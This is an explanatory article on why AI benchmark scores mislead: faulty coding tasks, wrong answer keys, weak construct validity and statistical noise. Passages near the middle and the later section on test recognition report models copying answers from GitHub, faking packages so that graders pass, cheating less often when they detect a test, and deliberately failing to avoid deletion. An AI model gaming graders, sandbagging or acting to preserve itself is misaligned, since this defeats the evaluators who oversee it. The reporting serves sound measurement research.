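Loosening any test lets more patches pass, so as a control, the researchers made the same model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. Of the patches that had failed those tests, 29% then passed. Most of those the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one, so loosening had let in some wrong answers. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on how many of the rejected patches were correct. Counting the full 61% as correct would add between 33 and 60 solved tasks to each submission, or up to 12 percentage points.

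Tests also accept wrong patches, and these errors are just as large. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a project that added tests to catch plausible but wrong patches. The added tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions. A submission with 400 passes would lose about 80 under the stronger tests and gain at most 60 under the looser ones. The two kinds of error partly cancel in a total, but they occur on different tasks and affect some models more than others. The looser tests changed the rank of 28 of the 30 submissions, and the stronger tests changed all 30.

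When OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified over these faults and the leaked answers, it advised other developers to report SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### The retraction on SWE-Bench Pro

That advice lasted until July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how the company audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro after the best score on them rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts, and these tasks then went through two parallel reviews.

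In one review, AI agents examined each task several times with access to the project's code, to tell true omissions from details that a careful programmer would infer from nearby files. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This pipeline found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other review, five experienced software engineers formed their own view of each task before consulting the pipeline's analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

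These percentages are shares of the whole public set, unlike February's. But both reviews covered only the tasks the filter had flagged, so they missed any faults in the other 445.

The figures also imply something odd about the best score. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task earns 70 points from them. A score of 80.3% therefore includes at least 10.3 points from broken tasks. In general, for a score S and a broken share b,

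points from broken tasks ≥ S − (1 − b).

| Estimate of the broken share | Most that sound tasks can supply | Least that broken tasks supplied | Share of tasks with weak tests as the main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, 27.4% | 72.6 points | 7.7 points | 4.1% |
| OpenAI's summary, 30% | 70.0 points | 10.3 points | – |
| Engineers, 34.1% | 65.9 points | 14.4 points | 9.4% |

If the 30% estimate is right, the model passed at least a third of the broken tasks, and at least an eighth of its passes came from tasks that OpenAI considers unfit to measure anything. The true shares are probably larger, since the model is unlikely to have solved every sound task.

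Weak tests explain some of this, because a task with weak tests is broken and easy to pass, but they don't seem to explain all of it. Even if the model passed every task in the last column, 3.6 points would remain unexplained on the pipeline's figures and 5.0 on the engineers'. The engineers often found more than one fault in a task, so weak tests may also have helped the model pass some tasks that the engineers filed under another heading.

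The model may also have passed broken tasks by guessing what the tests required. If a test accepts only one of several correct solutions, a model that happens to choose that one passes. Aggarwal and Hu found a few tasks whose tests require an arbitrary choice, such as a particular order for a list, and nearly all the top submissions made that choice. A model that follows a project's existing habits will often make the same choice. The 31% success rate on flagged SWE-bench Verified tasks is close to the third needed here, although memorized solutions may also have contributed to it.

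The remaining explanation is that the model had seen the answers or looked them up. When Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, reviewed its own benchmark, it found that one leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of them. The other 114 tasks are 15.6% of the benchmark, more than enough to account for the 10.3 points. But those 114 are not necessarily the broken tasks, and OpenAI's 80.3% may come from a model or a test environment with fewer chances to copy. All three explanations probably contribute, but the published totals are not enough to work out how many points each accounts for.

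### Scale AI's repairs

Scale AI released a corrected version of the benchmark in October 2026. Dan and colleagues report that they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. The table groups the 480 repaired or discarded tasks by their main fault.

| Main fault | Tasks repaired or discarded | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| The grading software or test environment decides the result, whatever the solution | 247 | Lowers |
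| The tests require something the instructions never state | 141 | Lowers |
| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 34 | Mostly raises |
| The instructions give away the solution or the tests | 22 | Raises |
| The instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Lowers |
| Other | 21 | Unclear |

This table includes two-thirds of the tasks, compared with OpenAI's 30%, mainly because Scale AI counted small repairs. For 223 tasks, the only specific change was to files used in grading, often to stop the grader running tests from unrelated parts of the project. Small faults can still change a result. The old grader could not install its tests if the model had edited a supporting file that the tests also changed, and a correct solution sometimes had to edit such a file. That fault alone caused 44 runs to fail across Claude Opus 5 and another model, GLM-5.3.

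The team repaired the instructions and left the hidden tests almost untouched, reasoning that weakening a test to suit a prompt changes what the benchmark measures. After each edit, a colleague who had seen neither the original task nor its solution tried to solve the new version, and the team accepted the edit only if that person's code passed. A passing solution is better evidence than another reader's opinion, because it shows that the instructions are sufficient for someone who does not know the answer.

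Scores on the repaired set are very high. Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the 642 tasks (99.4%). Some of the rise in scores clearly comes from the repairs. In a group of 27 tasks with corrected instructions, there were 18 that no system tested on the old version had solved.

Part of the rise may also come from how the team looked for faults. It ran Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on every task, investigated their failures, and repaired or discarded the tasks it found faulty. This method removes faults that made those two models fail, but may leave faults that would affect only other models. The original fixes also remain public, so scores on the repaired set could still reflect memorised answers.

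OpenAI proposed having experienced developers write new tasks specifically for testing. That removes the mismatch between an old bug report and an old fix, but people who write new tasks also leave things out. *TestJack* (2026) found underspecified prompts in 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark whose tasks were written for testing. However, an unclear prompt distorts a score only if the tests accept only one interpretation, and in at least one of these tasks, solutions based on either interpretation pass the official tests.

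### Wrong answer keys

Coding benchmarks receive most of the attention, but they may be among the better ones. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major faults in 25.7% of all tasks, with rates of 14.1% for coding, 41.5% for medicine and 42.2% for safety. The agent also flagged the pylint and SymPy items without seeing OpenAI's account of them. When people checked 56 of the reported major faults, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%, so the rates are only rough estimates.

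In a question-and-answer benchmark, the usual grading fault is an error in the answer key. A model then loses the mark for a right answer and gains it for making the same mistake as the key. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of the questions in the MMLU exam contain some error, based on a hand-checked sample called *MMLU-Redux*. Errors are more common in some subjects than in others. In the virology sample, 57% of the questions were faulty, and about a third of the sample had a wrong answer in the key.

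An error rate of 6.49% matters little when models score 40%, but it could account for most of the ten points missing from a score of 90%, although a model can get some unclear questions right by luck. A score well above the percentage of questions that are sound would be suspicious for the same reason as the 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, because the model would have to be reproducing mistakes in the answer key.

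Hard exams are especially prone to wrong answer keys because of how their makers select the questions. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) set out to collect expert questions that the leading models of the day could not answer correctly. They discarded any exact-answer question if a model's answer matched the key. A question with a wrong key easily passes this filter, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

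Suppose that 5 of every 100 submitted questions have wrong answer keys, and that models can answer 80% of the other 95. The filter removes those 76 questions and leaves 19. It also leaves all 5 faulty questions, assuming that no model repeats the key's mistake. The share of questions with wrong keys therefore rises from 5% to 21% (5 of 24). Human reviewers could have caught these errors, but the exam's reviewers did not have to work through a solution if it would take more than five minutes.

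For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions with subject experts. They confirmed 668 as they stood, revised 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689. One faulty question was about a technique for speeding up language models, in which a small model drafts text and a large one accepts or rejects each piece. The task was to say how often a model doing both jobs would accept its own draft. The answer key gave a rate below 100%, on the grounds that different hardware operations round numbers slightly differently. But the question was about the theoretical rate, which is exactly 100%.

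Fewer than 1,143 of the revised questions had bad answers, because many revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies the answer, which doesn't affect the score. Most of the faulty answers were incorrect, rather than only vague or badly formatted.

The corrections raised models' scores by about 7 to 11 points on the full set of text questions, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. GPT-5.2 went from 33.4% to 43.3% overall. The seven models in the main comparison kept the same order, apart from two that had been tied. The wrong answer keys had therefore lowered scores substantially but barely affected the ranking, which is reassuring for anyone who used the exam only to compare models. There is some risk of circularity, because the reviewers consulted several models' answers when deciding which keys to doubt, although human experts made the final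 decisions.

### Passing without doing the task

Agents are harder to grade because they act on a computer, and the grader has to interpret the state they leave it in. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) set out two requirements. A task should be solvable only by an agent with the ability being tested, and the grader should report success only when the agent has done the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven failed the first requirement and seven failed the second.

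Zhu and colleagues' simplest example is τ-bench, which tests agents on customer service. Some of its airline requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow to be changed, and the agent should refuse them. An agent that returned an empty response to every request passed these tasks and scored 38% on the airline section, ahead of an agent built on GPT-4o at 35%. Zhu and colleagues also showed that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without completing any jobs.

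Dan and colleagues saw ordinary models exploit a grader during their 2026 review. The original SWE-Bench Pro software graded each solution on the same simulated machine the agent had been using, so anything the agent had changed there could affect the result. A few agents could not download a software package they needed, so they made an imitation of it outside the patch they were submitting. Their solutions passed on that machine but failed on a clean one, and would also have failed for a customer who received only the patch.

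The models may have been trying to get the code to run rather than to deceive anyone, but the effect on the score is the same. Scale AI now copies each patch to a fresh machine before grading it. It has also checked that an empty patch fails all 642 tasks, a test that would have exposed the problem in τ-bench. Neither precaution catches a fake that the agent puts inside the patch, so the team also searches the patches for signs of fakes.

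### Cheaper fault-finding

As models improve, they expose these faults and also make them easier to find. OpenAI says of its July audit that models can now read prompts, tests and failed attempts in a depth that was recently too expensive at this scale. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that an AI audit of 50 complex bioinformatics tasks cost under $15 and that its method caught defects human reviewers had missed. Answer keys can be even cheaper to check. In a December 2026 preprint covered by EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions and narrowed these to 69 disputed ones. The keys were wrong for 63 of them, and the answer the models shared was right in 61 cases.

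People still have to decide whether each reported fault is real. Scale AI's 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the review, and they left 45 of the 200 tasks flagged in its final audits unchanged because they found that the reported fault was not real. Studying models' failures also reveals few weak tests, because weak tests let wrong solutions pass. But strong models are better than weak ones at exposing tests that are too strict. Scale AI's study of failed runs flagged 39 tasks that a comparison of the instructions with the tests had missed, because some faults appear only when a capable model writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

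## Do the tasks represent the ability or the work they are named after?

A benchmark with correct answer keys and no leaked solutions can still mislead if its name covers more than its tasks test. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, which is a very good result for making specified changes to existing projects. But software engineers also decide what to build, talk to its users and keep it running.

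A benchmark's construct is the ability it is meant to measure, and construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of that ability. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for traits such as personality, which nobody can measure directly. Nobody can directly measure "reasoning" or "safety" in AI models either. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) sets out the kinds of evidence that would help establish construct validity.

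### A medical exam as a measure of medical advice

Suppose a model scores 92% on a medical licensing exam, and a company wants to treat the score as a measure of how well the model can advise patients. Five kinds of evidence would help show whether that interpretation is justified.

Content validity depends on whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability. The exam covers much of the knowledge an adviser needs, but a typical question describes a patient whose history somebody has already taken. An adviser has to get that history from the patient, explain the answer in words the patient knows, and check that the patient has understood. The exam's content therefore supports claims about medical knowledge much better than claims about medical advice.

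Convergent validity is a test's agreement with other measures of the same ability. Models that do well on a multiple-choice medical exam, for example, should also get good ratings from doctors who read their conversations with patients. A high correlation with a second multiple-choice exam would be weaker evidence, since the shared format could produce the correlation.

The scores should also correlate less strongly with tests of other abilities, a property called discriminant validity. If the medical exam ranks models in the same order as a law exam and a history quiz, it may be measuring general exam skill, in which case the company has learned little about the models' medical ability in particular.

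Predictive validity is how well a benchmark score forecasts a later outcome, such as whether patients who consult a higher-scoring model choose the right care more often. Testing this requires a trial with real people, and one at Oxford found that models' clinical knowledge did not carry over to their conversations with the public.

Ecological validity is how closely the conditions of a test resemble the conditions of use. An exam question is complete, correctly spelled and accompanied by a list of possible answers, whereas a worried parent asking about a sick child may type half a sentence, forget to mention the medicine the child has already taken, and have no list to choose from.

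Freiesleben and Zezulka express the general point in a formula:

M ∧ A → I.

A measurement supports an inference only under certain assumptions. Inferring from an exam score that a model would get about 92% of similar questions right requires the usual statistical assumptions about a test set. If the company infers that the model can advise patients, it must also assume that patients supply the facts as fully as the exam does, and exam data cannot test that assumption.

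This is why a perfectly repeatable score can still be invalid. In a hypothetical example, model A gets 92% on the exam every time and model B gets 88% every time. In conversation, A asks few questions, so the fact that decides the case comes out only half the time, while B gets it out 80% of the time. Suppose that each model matches its exam accuracy when it has the fact and gives good advice 30% of the time when it doesn't. The share of conversations that end in good advice is then

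- for A, 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.61;
- for B, 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.76.

A thousand more runs of the exam would confirm A's four-point lead, and patients would still be better off with B.

### The museum of everything

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares benchmarks presented as measures of "general" abilities to a museum in a 1974 *Sesame Street* book. The museum is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world, and has rooms for categories such as carrots and things you find on a wall. When the Muppet Grover thinks he has seen it all, he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

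Raji and colleagues argue that the makers of "general" benchmarks mostly assemble whatever tasks are easy to get, and that researchers then treat success on the collection as progress towards the ability it is named after. Their two main examples are ImageNet and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a collection of English-language tasks. ImageNet's makers described it as the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world, and one of them later called it an attempt to map the entire world of objects. Yet dozens of the categories in its best-known contest were dog breeds, a selection that doesn't follow from any theory of vision.

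Early benchmarks were much narrower in scope. Raji and colleagues trace them to the purchase of computers. Reports from 1962 compared machines on sample jobs, and by 1976 the US government was running standard test programs for functions such as file management and word processing when it bought equipment. DARPA's contests of the 1980s also tested specific jobs, such as turning speech into text. A buyer who wanted one of these jobs done could see how the score related to it.

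The museum comparison is somewhat too broad if it is only about size, because every test is finite and an opinion poll of a thousand people can represent a country well. But a pollster has a defined population and a method of drawing people from it, and nobody has a list of all the tasks that make up "language understanding". The argument is therefore strong against a benchmark of general reasoning and much weaker against a benchmark of American tax returns, where someone could list the types of return and sample from each. It also doesn't show that models lack general abilities, since a model may have broad skills that a haphazard collection of tasks measures badly.

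### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues checked how often benchmark makers deal with these problems. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They searched the titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which narrowed the set to 2,189 papers, and then used GPT-4o mini to screen those down to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark and reported language models' results on it. The reviewers then answered the same questions about each paper's definitions, tasks, scoring and claims.

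About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but in 47.8% of those the definition was contested, as it is for "harmlessness". In total, about 59% of the papers either gave no definition or measured something whose meaning the field has not agreed on.

Benchmark makers often chose tasks for convenience. They relied entirely on easily obtained data in 12.3% of the papers, and partly in another 27.0%. Only 17.1% of the papers used any random sampling from a defined range of tasks, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Convenience can bias a test in ways that are hard to see. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles large numbers.

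Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to. Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark makers:

1. Define the ability precisely, including what the definition leaves out.
2. Measure that ability and nothing else, for example by checking whether a strict answer format is costing models marks.
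3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range, by random or stratified sampling where possible.
4. Explain the limits of any data taken from older benchmarks or exams.
5. Prepare for contamination, and keep some items private.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors, to see whether models fail for lack of the ability or for some other reason.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures the ability.

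They apply this checklist to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and find it generally valid for measuring school arithmetic. Its makers also present it as a probe of "informal reasoning", but the evidence for this is weaker because a model can fail a problem by misreading the story or making a calculation error. The same score can therefore measure a specific skill well but a broader ability poorly.

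The review's percentages are approximate. Two people reviewed each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also measures only what papers report, and a benchmark may be valid even if its makers never argued that it was. It leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and some of the scores in vendors' slides come from those.

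### Putting a number on validity

Convergent and discriminant validity are claims about correlations, so in principle anyone with enough scores can test them. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, starts from factor analysis, which psychologists use to study intelligence and personality. For one model, the method assumes that

x = Lf + e,

where x is the list of the model's benchmark scores, f is a shorter list of hidden capabilities, L is a table of weights showing how much each benchmark depends on each capability, and e is error peculiar to each benchmark, such as confusing instructions. Two mathematics benchmarks have convergent validity if both have substantial weights on the same capability. They have discriminant validity if a history quiz has a much smaller weight on it.

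With language models, this method runs into the effect of size. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so nearly all scores rise together. An earlier study had found a single factor behind most benchmark results and named it "artificial general ability". Kearns suspected that this factor was mostly a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. In Kearns's "structured capabilities model", each capability therefore depends on size from the start:

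f = w·log(n) + ε,

where n is the number of parameters, w sets how strongly size affects each capability, and ε is whatever size does not explain. Kearns also transforms the scores to allow for an S-shaped relationship, in which accuracy starts at the level of guessing, rises, and levels off near 100%.

Kearns applied both the standard method and the structured model to the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles on topics such as logic, sarcasm and dates. The standard method produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. The structured model produced three sizeable factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets them as simple counting and parsing, reasoning that needs a feel for meaning, and keeping track of many steps.

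That looks like progress, but it isn't clear that accounting for size produced it. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped transformation but without size, and its three main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size. The transformation alone seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Including size did improve the balance between accuracy and simplicity on standard statistical criteria. When Kearns used the capabilities to predict scores on a group of tasks left out of the analysis, the structured model beat a rival method on 12 of 19 groups, but the average improvement was not statistically significant.

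The statistical model also assumes that all questions within a group are equally difficult and that the 4,395 AI models are a sample from some population, although many of them are closely related. The study that found the general factor had cut a similar list from 3,862 models to 591 to remove redundant ones. Kearns named the factors after seeing the results, so the names are interpretations. The method also requires each model's size, which many companies keep secret.

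Even a perfect fit would provide only convergent and discriminant evidence. Correlations among tasks can show that several of them measure the same thing, but not that the thing is useful at work. All 19 groups of tasks are multiple-choice, and Kearns acknowledges that they are contrived.

### The work that benchmarks leave out

The content validity of a benchmark that claims to represent work depends largely on how much of that work its tasks cover. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents with the US labour market, using O*NET, a government database that breaks 1,016 occupations down into tasks and skills. A language model matched a sample of the benchmarks' tasks to the database, and in a check of 90 examples its matches agreed with human annotators' about 90% of the time.

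The benchmarks were overwhelmingly about computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US jobs. Management made up 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work 0.3%, although 88% of management tasks and 70% of legal tasks are digital. The benchmarks focused mostly on two skills, getting information and working with computers, and largely left out dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs. Wang and colleagues think convenience explains much of this, because benchmark makers favour work with clear instructions and results that a program can check.

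A benchmark can be useful without mirroring the labour market. A software company can reasonably ignore legal work, and better programming may also help agents with other jobs. Employment is only a rough guide to demand for AI products, since people ask chatbots about many things besides work. The imbalance matters when somebody averages these benchmarks and calls the result a measure of how well agents do "work".

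Even within a well-covered occupation, benchmarks tend to leave out the same features of real use. Language is the most obvious omission. GLUE tests only English, so a high score on it is no evidence about a product for Swahili speakers. Many items also end with the model's first answer, whereas a user may correct the model twenty messages later, and it then has to work out which of its earlier conclusions still hold.

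Unclear requests are harder to include because they make grading less fair. Scale AI's repairs to the instructions in SWE-Bench Pro made the grading much fairer but the tasks less like ordinary bug reports, where part of the job is to notice ambiguities and ask about them. A test could reward good questions, but it would need a simulated or real user to answer them.

Fixed test questions also go out of date. If an exam's answer key recommends a drug that a regulator withdraws the following year, the exam will still reward models for recommending it and penalize those with current knowledge. A product for doctors or lawyers has to account for such changes every week.

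### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two newer benchmarks try to test a wider range of real work. OpenAI's GDPval has tasks from 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to the US economy, according to *UpBench* (2025). Expert graders compare the model's work with a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) presents a benchmark in which an agent has to complete whole projects from online freelance markets. The paper says these projects come from actual transactions, whereas GDPval tests kinds of task that many professions share, such as writing and web searches.

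Wang and colleagues measured how much of the labour market various benchmarks touch. The counts below are worked out from their percentages.

| Benchmark | Tasks in the benchmark or public set | Job families covered, of 23 | Skills covered, of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 | 11 (47.8%) | 24 (58.5%) |
| Remote Labor Index | 9 | 5 (21.7%) | 7 (17.1%) |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 3 (13.0%) | 7 (17.1%) |
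| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 4 (17.4%) | 12 (29.3%) |
| All 43 together | 72,342 | 13 (56.5%) | 35 (85.4%) |

GDPval covers more skills than any other benchmark in the study and ties for the most job families, though it has less than a tenth as many tasks as SWE-bench. This supports Bean and colleagues' advice that a small, well-chosen set of tasks can be worth more than a large one. The Remote Labor Index's figures may be low partly because the analysis included only nine of its projects.

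Coverage here requires only one matching task. GDPval has 220 tasks for 44 occupations, an average of five each, and five pieces of work would not be enough to decide whether to hire an accountant. Twelve job families have no tasks at all, although some of those involve mostly physical labour. Both benchmarks also consist of work that can be described in advance and handed over, which leaves out much of what a manager or a nurse does in a day.

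*JobBench* (2026) makes a different criticism of both benchmarks, arguing that they select tasks mainly by economic value and so tell "a replacement story". A company that wants to help its staff might prefer a test built around the tasks they would like to hand over, which may not be the ones that cost the most in wages.

The results can also sound broader than they are. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) quotes a GDPval score of 74.9% for GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken. The score means that graders judged the model's work at least as good as a human professional's in about three-quarters of comparisons, on tasks from 44 occupations. It doesn't mean that the model could do three-quarters of professional work, and it doesn't show how bad the model's work was in the remaining quarter.

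### What an average hides

Perrett and colleagues tested how bad a model's failures can be. In 2016, teams of statisticians had competed to write a program to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 simulated datasets. The organisers had generated the data, so they knew the true effects. The teams worked from written instructions, without seeing the datasets. Perrett and colleagues gave the same instructions to ChatGPT Codex 5.2 twenty times and ran each resulting program on all the datasets.

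| Result | Programs, of 20 |
|---|---|
| Estimates about as accurate as those of mid-ranking human entries | 8 |
| Worse, but not catastrophic | 4 |
| Catastrophically wrong | 5 |
| Failed to run | 3 |

Errors are in standard deviations of the outcome, a unit in which 0.8 counts as a large effect. The five catastrophic programs had typical errors of about 3, 1,160, 2,573, 112 billion and 219 billion. The errors of the nine original human entries varied by only about 0.03.

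If a benchmark counted an entry as correct when it matched a mid-ranking human, this model would score 40%. A model whose other twelve programs all fell slightly below that standard would get the same score but be very different to work with. Averaging the size of the errors instead of counting passes does not help much. The 17 programs that ran had an average error of about 19 billion, which is not representative of any of them. A buyer needs the whole distribution of results, or at least the share that are worse than the buyer can tolerate.

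The experiment is weaker evidence against AI products than its title suggests. It tested one model, which has since been overtaken, on one task. The human entries came from specialists who had chosen to compete and presumably believed in the work they submitted, whereas the model's twenty programs were every draft it produced. Anyone who ran the worst of them on a practice dataset would have seen immediately that something was wrong. The program with an error of 3 is probably more dangerous to use than the one with an error of 219 billion, because its results might look believable.

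How much a rare disaster matters depends on what people do with the output. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss this as consequential validity, using weather forecasts as their example. A benchmark can help officials choose between forecasting models only if its scores reflect the consequences of the decisions they will make. A model that misses hurricanes could be the worse choice even if it is slightly better on most days and has a better average score.

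An average score also doesn't show how a model behaves when it doesn't have the answer. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. For the remaining 40, the first responds "I don't know", while the second answers anyway and gets 5 right by luck. The second ranks higher, with a score of 65 to 60, although it also gave 35 false answers that a user might believe.

Some tests give models no way to answer "I don't know." On the leaderboard that supplied Kearns's data, the harness takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, so every model answers every question. Eight of the 19 task groups have only two options, so random guessing would score 50% on them on average.

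A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points and "I don't know" earns 0, a model that has probability p of being right gains on average

p − k(1 − p)

by answering. This is positive only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With no penalty, guessing always pays. With a penalty of 1 point, answering pays only above 50% confidence, and with a penalty of 3 points only above 75%. The right penalty depends on the product. A tool that suggests film titles can afford to guess, while one that advises on drug doses needs a high threshold. A benchmark that applies one penalty, or none, to every question has already made that choice for its readers.

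### When the model recognises the test

Language models increasingly detect when they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. The model disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so testers who rely on its own remarks would miss most cases. The 80% figure would be weaker evidence that the model can recognize tests if it also often mistook ordinary use for a test.

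*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months. Testers' other ways of checking models are also getting weaker. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people follow what a model is doing, partly by reading its written reasoning, are declining.

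Whether a model recognizes that it is being tested matters most for tests of conduct, such as whether it takes forbidden shortcuts. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

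An OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), looked at long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models in the study made the right decision less often in safety evaluations than in comparable situations from real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing.

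Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions. This may also explain the Fable 5.2 result, because peralice's extra line mentioned behaviour and so hinted at what the test measured.

Tests of ability are less affected by a model knowing that it is being tested, since that knowledge alone won't help it solve a hard problem, but a model can still fail on purpose. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although it had not been instructed to preserve itself.

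Benchmark scores can overstate or understate how a model performs in real use, so subtracting a fixed amount can't correct them. OpenAI has started to directly track the difference between its safety evaluations and real use, but this requires records of what the model does in a working product, which outside testers seldom have.

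## Can scores tell good models apart?

A buyer choosing between two models usually sees scores a few points apart, such as 82% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified. Even if the tasks are sound and neither model has seen the answers, the gap may come from luck, how testers ran each model, or the choice of which results to publish.

### How much of a score is luck

The questions in a benchmark may happen to suit a model. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculates how far this luck is likely to move a score from the model's average over all similar questions.

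Call the average p. On a randomly drawn item, the model scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. The variance of that result, meaning its average squared distance from p, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Averaging over n independent items divides the variance by n. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the score, is the square root of the result:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

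The standard error of an 80% score on 500 items is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the model's average over the whole population of items could plausibly be anywhere from 76.5% to 83.5%. If two models each have a standard error of 1.8 points and the errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(1.8² + 1.8²) = 2.5 points. The 95% interval for that difference is about ±5 points, so a two-point lead could easily be due to chance.

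### Comparing models item by item

That calculation overstates the uncertainty in the difference between the scores when both models answer the same 500 items, because an unusually easy set of items raises both scores. Miller recommends comparing the models item by item instead.

Suppose both models solve 385 items and both fail 75. Model A alone solves another 25, and model B alone solves another 15, so A scores 82% and B scores 80%. Subtracting B's result from A's on each item gives 1 for 25 items, −1 for 15 and 0 for the other 460. The average difference is 10/500, or 2 points, and its standard error is

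√((40/500 − 0.02²)/500) = 0.0126,

or about 1.3 points. That is half the figure for independent scores, but the 95% interval for A's lead still runs from −0.5 to 4.5 points. The comparison depends on the 40 items where the models disagree, and a fair coin tossed 40 times would split at least as unevenly as 25 to 15 about 15% of the time. With 40 disagreements, A would have to win 27 to 13, a lead of 2.8 points, before the result became significant at the usual 5% level.

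Two total scores on a vendor's slide are not enough to do this, but anyone can do it for SWE-bench Verified because its public records list the tasks each submission solved.

Some of the luck in a benchmark score comes from the model, which may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models in two harnesses. Scores from single runs of the same setup varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. The researchers warn that reported improvements of two or three points may be noise.

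The 1.8-point standard error already includes this randomness, since it assumes one attempt per item. Averaging several attempts per item reduces the error from this randomness, but not the error from which items happen to be in the benchmark. In one of Miller's examples, where item difficulty is spread evenly, six attempts per item cut the variance by five-ninths, and no number of attempts could cut it by more than two-thirds.

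Miller also calculates that, under plausible assumptions, a benchmark needs about 1,000 independent questions to detect a true difference of three points 80% of the time. GPQA-Diamond, a widely quoted set of difficult science questions, has 198. With that many questions and one answer to each, the smallest difference a tester could detect that reliably is 13.2 points, or 7.5 points with ten answers to each.

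### Small sets and related items

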